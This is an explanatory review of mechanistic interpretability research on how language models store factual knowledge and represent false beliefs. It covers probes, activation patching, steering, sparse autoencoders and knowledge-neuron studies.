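# How large language models represent and retrieve world knowledge and theory of mind: what mechanistic studies have found

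## What is being investigated, and in which models

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Developers train these networks on very large collections of text, and for most of the training the only task is to predict the next word. Nobody writes answers into the program, but the finished models answer questions about history, physical objects and what a character in a story believes. The program's code fills only a few screens, according to Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*. A trained model differs from an untrained one almost entirely in the values of billions of numbers that training has adjusted.

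Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what those numbers do. Researchers record the values a model computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and check whether the answer changes. Among other things, they study how a network trained to predict the next word stores knowledge of the world and how it infers what someone believes.

### A fact and a false belief

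One example of world knowledge is that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German. A model that has this fact will give a high probability to "German" after the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Researchers break a fact like this into a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and an attribute (German). The prompt names only the subject and the relation, so the attribute has to come from something the network learned in training. A correct answer does not show what the network learned, which could be this specific fact about Merkel or looser associations, such as between German politicians and the German language, from which the answer follows.

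The standard example for beliefs comes from developmental psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The test is to predict where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, tested autistic children with a puppet play of this kind, using normally developing children and children with Down's syndrome as controls. They took the method from Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner.

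The right answer is the basket. Leslie (2000) explains that reaching it requires considering both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is, which Anne has made false. Someone who considers only the marble's real location will say the box. A careful tester also asks where the marble really is, because a child or model that always named the first place in the story would correctly say where Sally will look without considering her belief.

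Psychologists call the ability behind the right answer theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978) used the term, in a study of chimpanzees, for an individual's attributing mental states such as beliefs, knowledge and intentions to himself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them makes it possible to predict behaviour. The marble story tests only the prediction, not whether the individual reached it by attributing mental states. A correct prediction is weak evidence of such attribution in a language model, because its training text contains a great many stories, quite possibly including this one.

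### Hinton's family-tree network

The question about knowledge is older than language models. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the training procedure that language models still depend on. The procedure measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, then works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error. It then adjusts the strength of each connection, or weight, slightly to reduce the error. One of their demonstrations was a network that learned two family trees. Hinton (1986) described this network more fully in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*.

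The two family trees, one English and one Italian, have the same shape and twelve people each. Twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew, niece) connect the people, which gives 104 triples of the form (person, relation, person). Given "Colin" and "has-aunt", the network should switch on the output units for Colin's two aunts, Margaret and Jennifer.

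The network had one input unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relations. This deliberately left out any information about who resembled whom, so Colin's input was no more similar to his sister Charlotte's than to an Italian grandmother's. The person's signal had to pass through a layer of only six units, and the relation's signal through another six. Both then fed into a central layer of twelve units, followed by a layer of six and an output layer with one unit for each of the 24 people. Multiplying out the layer sizes gives 576 connections.

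Hinton trained the network on 100 of the triples, sweeping through them 1,500 times, until it got all of them right. He then looked at the weights running from the 24 people to the six units:

- Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so that an English person and the Italian in the corresponding place had nearly the same pattern.
- Unit 2 tracked generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle one.
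- Unit 6 tracked the branch of the family a person came from.

None of these properties appears in the input or the output. Hinton argued that they make the regularities of the domain easy to express. If one unit encodes generation, the network can apply a single rule, that a husband belongs to the same generation as his wife, to many triples. None of the six units encoded sex. The network didn't need them to, because each relation word already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman). Hinton thought that a relation like "spouse", which doesn't specify sex, would have put more pressure on the network to encode it. What a network represents therefore depends on which properties its training task requires, and these are not always the ones a person would list first.

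The test used the four triples left out of training. The network completed all four correctly in one run and got three right in a second run, which started from different random weights. Simply pairing inputs with outputs would have failed, because the person in each test question had appeared in training with wrong answers but never with the right one. However, four questions are a small test, and the network had trouble generalising when many triples were missing from its training.

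Hinton also found a way to avoid the argument, which has continued ever since, about whether a network understands the concepts its units represent. One can list the people for whom a unit is active instead of claiming that the unit "means" old. A 2012 course lecture, *Learning to predict the next word*, used the same trees to show how back-propagation turns relational information into vectors that capture the meanings of words.

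### The question returns with GPT-3 and LaMDA

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, worked with Hinton on learning in neural networks in the 1980s. His network from that period, NETtalk, had about 200 units and 18,000 weights and learned to pronounce English text. In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, Sejnowski (2022) took up the old question for two much larger models, OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion.

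He drew on three published interviews with language models, which had led the interviewers to incompatible conclusions. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, found GPT-3 clueless. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, decided that LaMDA was sentient. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, also at Google, told LaMDA about a kindergarten scene in which Lucy picks a dandelion for Mateo and glances at Ramesh. Mateo squashes the flower in his fist, and Ramesh looks grimly satisfied. LaMDA suggested, when asked what Lucy might be thinking, that she felt slighted or thought Mateo was a bully. It described a crushed yellow flower when asked what Mateo would have in his hand. These replies draw on both plant knowledge and social inference, and Agüera y Arcas took them as a sign that the model could represent other minds.

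Sejnowski suspected that a model partly reflects the intelligence and expectations of the person interviewing it, an idea he called the "mirror hypothesis". To show how strongly a prompt can affect the answers, he put the same questions to GPT-3 under different instructions. When the prompt said only that GPT-3 was a highly intelligent question-answering bot, it gave the world record for walking across the English Channel as 10 hours and 33 minutes. When the prompt added that the bot replies "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions, it replied "Nonsense". The weights were the same both times, so the first answer does not prove that the model lacked the means to reject the question, though neither answer shows what those means are.

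The mirror hypothesis remained a conjecture in the essay. Sejnowski's only evidence was the three interviews and his own prompts. He proposed having human raters score the intelligence of interviewer and model to see whether the two correlate. He had a stronger argument that a model cannot simply parrot its training text. There is far more text than the weights could hold, so training must produce a more compact internal representation. That representation could still store a great many individual facts one by one. To identify it, he recommended analysing the activity of the hidden units, as neuroscientists analyse activity in brains.

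### The Merkel prompt inside a transformer

Hinton could see his whole network at a glance. Current language models are transformers, and tracing how one processes a prompt takes more steps. The outline below agrees with the one in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which leaves out some details of normalisation.

The model first splits the text into **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. A rare name may take several tokens. For example, "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". We assume that each word in our prompt is one token, which gives seven tokens, from "The" to "is". For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers.

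**The residual stream.** Each of the seven positions now has its own vector, and this vector passes up through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace it but adds to it:

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what that layer's attention heads contribute, and m(ℓ) is what its feed-forward part contributes. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, a view of the transformer that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because the contributions are added together, researchers can ask which component added a given piece of information, and where.

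**Attention heads.** A head copies information from earlier positions to later ones. It multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of weights, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "is", the head compares the query from "is" with the key from every position up to and including it. The comparison is a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. After scaling, a function called softmax turns the seven scores into positive weights that add up to one:

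weight on position c = softmax over c of (q · k_c / √n), where n is the length of the query vector.

If "Merkel" received a weight of 0.8 (an invented figure), the head would multiply the value vector at "Merkel" by 0.8, add the other six value vectors scaled by their smaller weights, multiply the sum by an output matrix, and add the result to the residual stream at "is". The query and key determine where the head copies information from, and the value determines what it copies.

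The vector at each position can contain information only from that position and earlier ones. The vector at "Angela" therefore cannot reflect the surname, and "Merkel" is the first position where the full name is available. The vector at "Merkel" can also reflect "mother tongue" because that phrase comes earlier in this prompt, but it could not in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", where the phrase comes later.

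**Feed-forward layers.** These work on one position at a time:

m = W₂ σ(W₁(a + x))

The matrix W₁ maps the vector to a larger set of intermediate values, the nonlinear function σ suppresses some of them, and W₂ maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. This step moves no information between positions, so information about Angela Merkel's language can only get from her name to "is" through attention heads, in one layer or over several.

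**Output.** After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing that token's vector with the vector at "is". The two models that Geva and colleagues studied have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Another softmax converts the scores into probabilities. To produce longer text, the system picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the computation again.

### Parameters and activations

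The matrices in this account are parameters, also called weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. The vectors, attention weights and intermediate values are activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt. Despite their name, attention weights are not parameters. Agüera y Arcas, in the article that Sejnowski reprints, roughly compares parameters to the strengths of synapses and activations to the changing activity of neurons.

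The two running examples differ in where the answer comes from. "German" is absent from the Merkel prompt, so the parameters must supply it, and researchers can ask where in the parameters it is. But if the basket in Sally's story becomes a drawer, or Sally becomes Tom, there is no stored fact about the character's belief to look up. The parameters can hold at most a general procedure for tracking who saw what. The model has to represent the belief itself in its activations as it processes the story, and that representation is lost when the activations are discarded. Sejnowski notes that a model without further training starts afresh with each person who uses it, like a patient who cannot form new long-term memories.

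### Closed models and their stand-ins

Outsiders cannot study the parameters or activations of GPT-3 and GPT-4 because OpenAI has not published the parameters. Users send text to the company's servers and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had not disclosed how it built and trained GPT-4, partly because of competition with Google and others. OpenAI's own researchers have extracted features from GPT-4. Everyone else can only vary the prompt and compare the answers, which has the difficulty that Sejnowski's Channel question illustrates.

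Outside researchers therefore use models whose parameters anyone can download. The ones that recur in this literature are OpenAI's early model GPT-2, EleutherAI's GPT-J, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's models, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Most of these come without their training data, but OLMo's is public, so researchers can search it for a particular fact or story.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to GPT-3 or GPT-4. The version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues examined has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-J has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, about a twenty-ninth as many as GPT-3. The models also differ in layout. In each GPT-J layer, the feed-forward part and the attention heads process the same input in parallel. Finding the same mechanism in models that differ in these ways makes it more plausible that other transformers use it too, but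 only inspecting GPT-4 could establish that GPT-4 does.

The choice of questions further limits what is studied. Geva and colleagues drew about 1,200 factual prompts for each model and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. This is sensible for studying how recall works, but it leaves out the cases where recall fails. The restriction is more limiting in research on beliefs. A small model that cannot follow the Sally-Anne story has no mechanism for following it, so researchers need to find open models large enough to succeed or simplify the story until a smaller one does.

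## How researchers read and test a model's internal states

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a prompt and save every activation it computes. For the seven-token Merkel prompt in the 48-layer GPT-2, the residual stream alone has one vector per token after each layer, or 336 in total. The numbers in these vectors are unlabeled. Some methods translate a vector into something a person can read, such as a category or a word, to show what information it contains. To learn whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the vector during a run and see what happens to the answer.

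### Linear probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier or regression that takes an activation vector h and returns a label or a number. Researchers train it on examples whose answers they know, and leave the language model unchanged. A linear probe for categories computes

softmax(Ah + b)

where training adjusts only the matrix A and the vector b. To test whether the vector at a person's surname reflects nationality, one could record it for a few thousand people, train the probe on most of them, and count how often it picks the right country for the others. A high score means that the vector contains information about nationality and that a simple calculation can extract it.

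With a more powerful probe this conclusion is less safe, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure the problem. They trained probes to read the part of speech of each word, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe on those. Grammar is no help with random tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

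selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely better at predicting the real tags but much better at memorising the random ones. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may only mean that a probe can identify the word more easily from that layer.

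Selectivity, however, reflects the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. Accuracy would not have changed if the control measured only the probe's capacity to memorise.

A control also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on states from different points in a model's written reasoning. These probes could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was, so the control shuffled the real labels among states from the same point. The study scored its probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284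 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so they were detecting more than position.

A probe with perfect controls can still find information that the model never uses. For example, it might read the number of tokens in the name "Merkel" from the vector there, even if that number doesn't affect the answer "German". One check is to delete the direction that the probe reads and see whether the answer changes. But the same information may also lie along other directions, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that deleting one direction does not test whether the model needs the information.

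### The logit lens and Patchscopes

A probe can only choose among categories that somebody defined beforehand. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses the model's own vocabulary instead. It takes the model's final step, which normally turns the last layer's vector into word probabilities, and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W_U h)

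where W_U is the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary. Applied at "is" in the Merkel prompt, layer by layer, it shows when "German" first becomes the leading candidate. It works poorly in early layers, where the vectors are not yet in the form that the final step expects. The tuned lens tries to correct this by first passing h through a linear map plus an offset, fitted so that the result resembles the last-layer vector.

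In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) had a language model describe a vector in words. They save a vector from one prompt, run the model on a second prompt containing a placeholder, and overwrite the placeholder's vector with the saved one. The second prompt determines what kind of answer the model gives. To find out which token a vector encodes, they used a prompt that repeats arbitrary words in the pattern "cat → cat; 135 → 135; ? →", where the question mark is the placeholder. In four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, this method predicted the model's eventual next token better than either lens from about layer 10 upwards.

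Researchers also followed the last word of "Alexander the Great" through the model's layers. The descriptions were first about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander. The model apparently needs several layers to combine the words of a name into one person.

The results support a narrower conclusion than these descriptions suggest. Suppose the second prompt is "The capital of X is", and the model produces "Paris" when a vector for France replaces X. The vector may only identify France and contain nothing about Paris, while the later layers supply the capital from their own parameters. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the remaining layers can decode the information from the vector.

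### Activation patching

To test whether activations affect an answer, researchers copy them from one run into another. Activation patching needs a pair of prompts that differ in one respect and a choice of which activations to copy. Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented:

1. **Clean run.** The prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The model gives "German" a probability of 0.80, and the researcher saves the activations.
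2. **Corrupted run.** The prompt is "The mother tongue of Emmanuel Macron is". "German" gets 0.05.
3. **Patched run.** The model processes the Macron prompt again, but after layer 12 the researcher overwrites the vector at "Macron" with the one saved at "Merkel". "German" rises to 0.65.

The patch has restored

(0.65 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%

of the effect. For this pair of prompts, then, that one vector is enough to carry most of the difference between Merkel and Macron. This does not put 80% of the fact in layer 12. The vector is a running sum of everything that the first 12 layers have added at that position, and a patch after layer 13 might restore 80% too.

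Patching can only find components that behave differently on the two prompts. Both prompts here ask for a mother tongue, so patching will miss any component that makes the answer a language rather than a city. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how the choice of prompts determines which components patching finds. For example, swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre in "The Colosseum is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" locates those that select which attribute to recall.

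The direction of the patch also matters. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run, as in the example, tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two components, A and B. If the answer requires both, restoring just one in the corrupted run doesn't recover the answer, because the other is still wrong. Corrupting either one in the clean run ruins the answer, so this direction finds both. If either component is enough by itself, restoring either one in the corrupted run recovers the answer, but corrupting just one in the clean run has no effect because the other is enough to produce the answer.

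Simpler methods remove an activation by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. Causal tracing, which researchers have used to look for stored facts, corrupts a run by adding random noise to the prompt's input vectors. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer pairs of real prompts, partly because zeros and noise tend to push the model further from its normal states.

### When other components compensate

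Transformers often contain backup components. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 predicts "Mary" with the help of attention heads that copy the name to the end of the sentence. When researchers removed one of these heads, other heads that had contributed little took over the copying. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the other components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that adds 10 points to the score of the right answer lowers the score by 3.

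A small drop in performance after removing a component is weak evidence that the component was unimportant, because other components can compensate for its loss. The compensation is incomplete, so the effect usually remains visible, but ranking components by the damage their removal does will underrate those that have a backup.

### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

Patching identifies which places in the network matter, but not what the network computes there. To test what those places compute, researchers can use causal abstraction. They write down an algorithm that might explain the behaviour, match each of its variables to a set of activations, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

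One standard test case is a small network that receives four items and must output true if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and false otherwise. A natural hypothesis is that it first computes two intermediate variables, Left (whether items 1 and 2 match) and Right (whether items 3 and 4 match), and then compares them. Suppose the base input is A, A, B, B and the second input is C, D, E, F.

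| | Left | Right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: A, A, B, B | true | true | true |
| Second input: C, D, E, F | false | false | true |
| Base input with Left taken from the second | false | true | false |

Both inputs give "true", but the algorithm predicts "false" when Left takes its value from the second input. To test the network, the researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold Left from the second run into the base run. If the network then outputs "false", it agrees with the algorithm, and that output can't have been copied from either run because both gave "true". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network and algorithm agree. The lookback experiments, which traced how a model works out what a character believes, use this kind of test.

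A variable rarely has its own dedicated neurons, so Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search. The method multiplies the activation vector h by a rotation matrix W to get new coordinates, z = Wh. It then swaps a fixed number of those coordinates between the two runs and rotates the result back. The swapped coordinates form a subspace, a small set of directions within the vector. Training adjusts only W, not the model's parameters, so that the outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on held-out test inputs.

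Because the search trains the map on the algorithm's own answers, the match it finds may reflect the map more than the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm matches almost any network that gives the right answers. The main assumption is that different inputs always lead to different activations, which seems close to true in practice. An unlimited map can then identify the exact input, compute what the algorithm would answer, and put the network into a state that yields that answer, even if the network itself doesn't run the algorithm.

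They also showed experimentally that this can happen, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was again to say who receives something, as in "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in models whose weights were still random, which cannot do the task.

Rotations are linear, which restricts them considerably. In the largest of these models, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Using a linear map also means assuming that the model stores the variable along straight directions, and there is good evidence that some information is not stored that way.

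In the four-item task, the linear maps found Left and Right in the early layers but much less clearly in the third, while the non-linear maps found them equally well in every layer. Claims about where a variable is located therefore depend partly on the type of map used. In a further test on new material, the non-linear map failed when the sentences contained names that were absent from its training. High interchange intervention accuracy is most informative when the map is linear, the test items are new, and the same procedure fails on an untrained model.

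### Steering, and why a good probe may steer badly

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + a‖h‖w

Here w is a direction of length one, ‖h‖ is the length of the original vector, and a sets the strength of the push. The push changes the model's behaviour, for example by making its wording more positive. A common choice for w is the mean difference, the average vector for examples with some property minus the average for examples without it. A successful push shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. A hard enough push in almost any direction will change the behaviour in some way.

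Researchers often take the direction that a probe has found and steer with it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this is sound. They used three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For each they computed a series of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ describes how the vectors vary among examples of the same class. With a small λ, the formula corrects strongly for that variation, which helps to separate the classes. With a very large λ, the correction disappears and only the mean difference is left. To keep the comparison fair, they measured how much each push changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences and compared directions at the same amount of disturbance.

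Sadeghi and Becker found that, in every model and for both concepts, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. When they tested ten layers per model, the same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But steering with the best truthfulness probe had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference.

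Suppose, for example, that one coordinate of the vector contains the concept plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. But changing the second coordinate doesn't help with steering, because it has nothing to do with the concept.

The result was less clear for sentiment, where the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. An intermediate direction did 27 to 56% better, but most of this advantage disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering were of the same kind. The study covers few concepts, and its probes were calculated from a formula instead of trained in the usual way. Still, it shows that a direction that detects a concept accurately may not control it, so a failed attempt to steer with a probe's direction is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

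### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

All of these methods start from a property or hypothesis that the researcher has already chosen. With sparse autoencoders, researchers can look for properties they haven't specified in advance. Sparse autoencoders address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this problem to superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others.

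A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network, which researchers train on a model's saved activations:

f = φ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

A sparse autoencoder converts a model's internal vector h into a much longer list of numbers f, then approximately reconstructs h from f. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping nearly all the entries of f at zero, so each vector is approximated by a sum of a few directions, called features. Researchers or another language model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it.

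In June 2024 OpenAI reported training an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Many of the features responded to recognisable subjects. But when GPT-4 ran on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of its own, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The features evidently missed much of what GPT-4 computes. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and outsiders still cannot repeat the work.

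An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one answer. To build one, researchers train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. They replace the model's feed-forward layers with these transcoders and draw a graph for a single prompt. The nodes are the active features, and the connections show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Because the graph describes this substitute network, researchers must test any claim about the original model by changing the features in that model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

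In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable the features are in five small open-weight models. They compared the 20 most active features for a sentence with those for a paraphrase chosen to cause as much change as possible. When the paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, an average of roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features remained, depending on the model and the type of substitute network. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, roughly 5 to 14 remained. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the one-word replacements. Even so, a feature label based on a single sentence is a hypothesis that needs testing on other wordings.

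### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

None of these techniques establishes when a pattern of activations counts as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria, all matters of degree, for saying that a model internally represents what is true.

Accuracy requires the representation to mark true sentences as true and false ones as false, on subjects the model can be expected to know. This is not enough, because many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any usable test set. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined probes that reached more than 80% accuracy on simple facts. When the test included negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%, which showed that the probes had not been detecting truth.

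Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false. It should also give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the representation should mark exactly one of the two as true. Again, a representation can pass this test while tracking something other than truth. What most Westerners believe, for instance, may be nearly as coherent as what is true.

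Uniformity means that one method of decoding works across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works for numbers or plants. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as partly a practical requirement, because a representation that needed a new decoder for every subject would be of little help in finding out what a model believes. The evidence they cite is mildly unfavourable, since the direction that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

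The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Suppose someone asks what to take in the rain, and the model recommends an umbrella. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence of use. The test is harder to apply to beliefs than to grammar. Switching the model's representation of a noun from plural to singular should change "are" to "is", but how changing a belief should affect the text depends on everything else the model is doing.

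These criteria concern what the model itself represents as true. To follow Sally's story, the model also has to represent her false belief about the marble. That representation is accurate if it matches what Sally believes, so a probe for truth would give the wrong answer.

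## How feed-forward layers store facts

When a model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", the answer comes from its parameters. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a transformer's blocks, and attention heads hold the rest. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for stored facts in the feed-forward layers, and there is good evidence that these layers supply much of what a model recalls about a person or a place. There is much less evidence that each fact has its own location that a researcher could find and rewrite.

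### Keys and values

With K for W₁, V for W₂, f for σ and x for the input vector, the formula given earlier for a feed-forward layer becomes

output = V f(Kx)

Each intermediate value belongs to one neuron. Neuron i owns one row of K, written kᵢ, and one column of V, written vᵢ, so the same formula can be written as a sum over neurons:

output = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

The better x matches kᵢ, the larger the multiple of vᵢ that the layer adds to the residual stream. If their dot product is negative, a function such as ReLU replaces it with zero, which switches the neuron off. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading the layer as a memory in which each row of K is a key that detects a pattern in the text and each column of V is a value that adds content likely to follow it. (Attention heads have separate keys and values.) In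 the simplest case, one key would respond to Angela Merkel's name and its value would push the output towards "German".

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined which text patterns activate neurons in a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 4,096 neurons with one key each, for a total of 65,536 keys. The researchers sampled ten keys per layer and computed each neuron's activation on every sentence in the training text, cut off after each word in turn. They gave the 25 strongest examples for each of the 160 keys to graduate students in language processing, who looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65 to 80% of the examples. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as texts ending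 in the word "substitutes". In higher layers, more keys responded to a topic, such as television shows, or to a relation, such as being part of something.

Geva and colleagues read each value vᵢ as the logit lens would, by scoring every token in the vocabulary against it. They then checked whether the top token matched the next word in the text that most activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. Above layer 10 the agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, so keys and values are related in the upper layers. In one of the clearest cases, the top token for a value in layer 15 was "part", and 92% of the 50 texts that most activated its key continued with that word, as in "owing in large part".

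A single neuron rarely determines what a layer adds. A typical text activated 10 to 50% of the neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its neurons. When a neuron agreed with the layer, the word being predicted was often a very common one like "the" or "of". Single neurons can still be informative, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports. But most of the patterns the students found are not facts, and their experiment did not test whether any neuron stores a fact.

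### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express particular facts. They used BERT, an early Google model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, and 27,738 facts such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". Each relation came with several wordings. To score a neuron whose normal activation is a, they raised it from zero to a in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability P of the right answer responded:

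score = a ∫₀¹ (∂P/∂w at w = αa) dα

where w is the value they gave the neuron at each step. They kept the neurons with high scores on most wordings of the same fact, since a neuron that responds to one phrasing probably reflects grammar or word choice. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of them, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. The small totals are partly a product of the settings, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average fell between two and five.

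Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only because they were highly active changed the probability by less than 2%. The fact's neurons responded to the relation as well as to the names. The neurons for Ireland and Dublin were strongly active on a sentence calling Dublin the capital of Ireland, and much less active on one praising Dublin as a destination.

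Rewriting facts was harder. To replace one answer with another, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from the value of each knowledge neuron and added eight times the new answer's vector. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, but the new answer became its top prediction in only 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons never made the new answer the top prediction.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to English grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts. Switching off the plural neuron made other plural words less likely, including "both" and "several". It also reduced the likelihood of "scattered", which is not plural but often comes before a plural word. Niu and colleagues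 concluded that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together and store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

One memory could hold both grammar and facts, so finding grammar in the same place is not a decisive objection. The neurons' limited effect on the model's answers is a more serious problem. Switching off the neurons for grammatical number reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. In tests of factual edits that Niu and colleagues cite, the success rate ranged from 1.66% to 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset. If a handful of neurons contained the fact, changing them should change the answer much more reliably.

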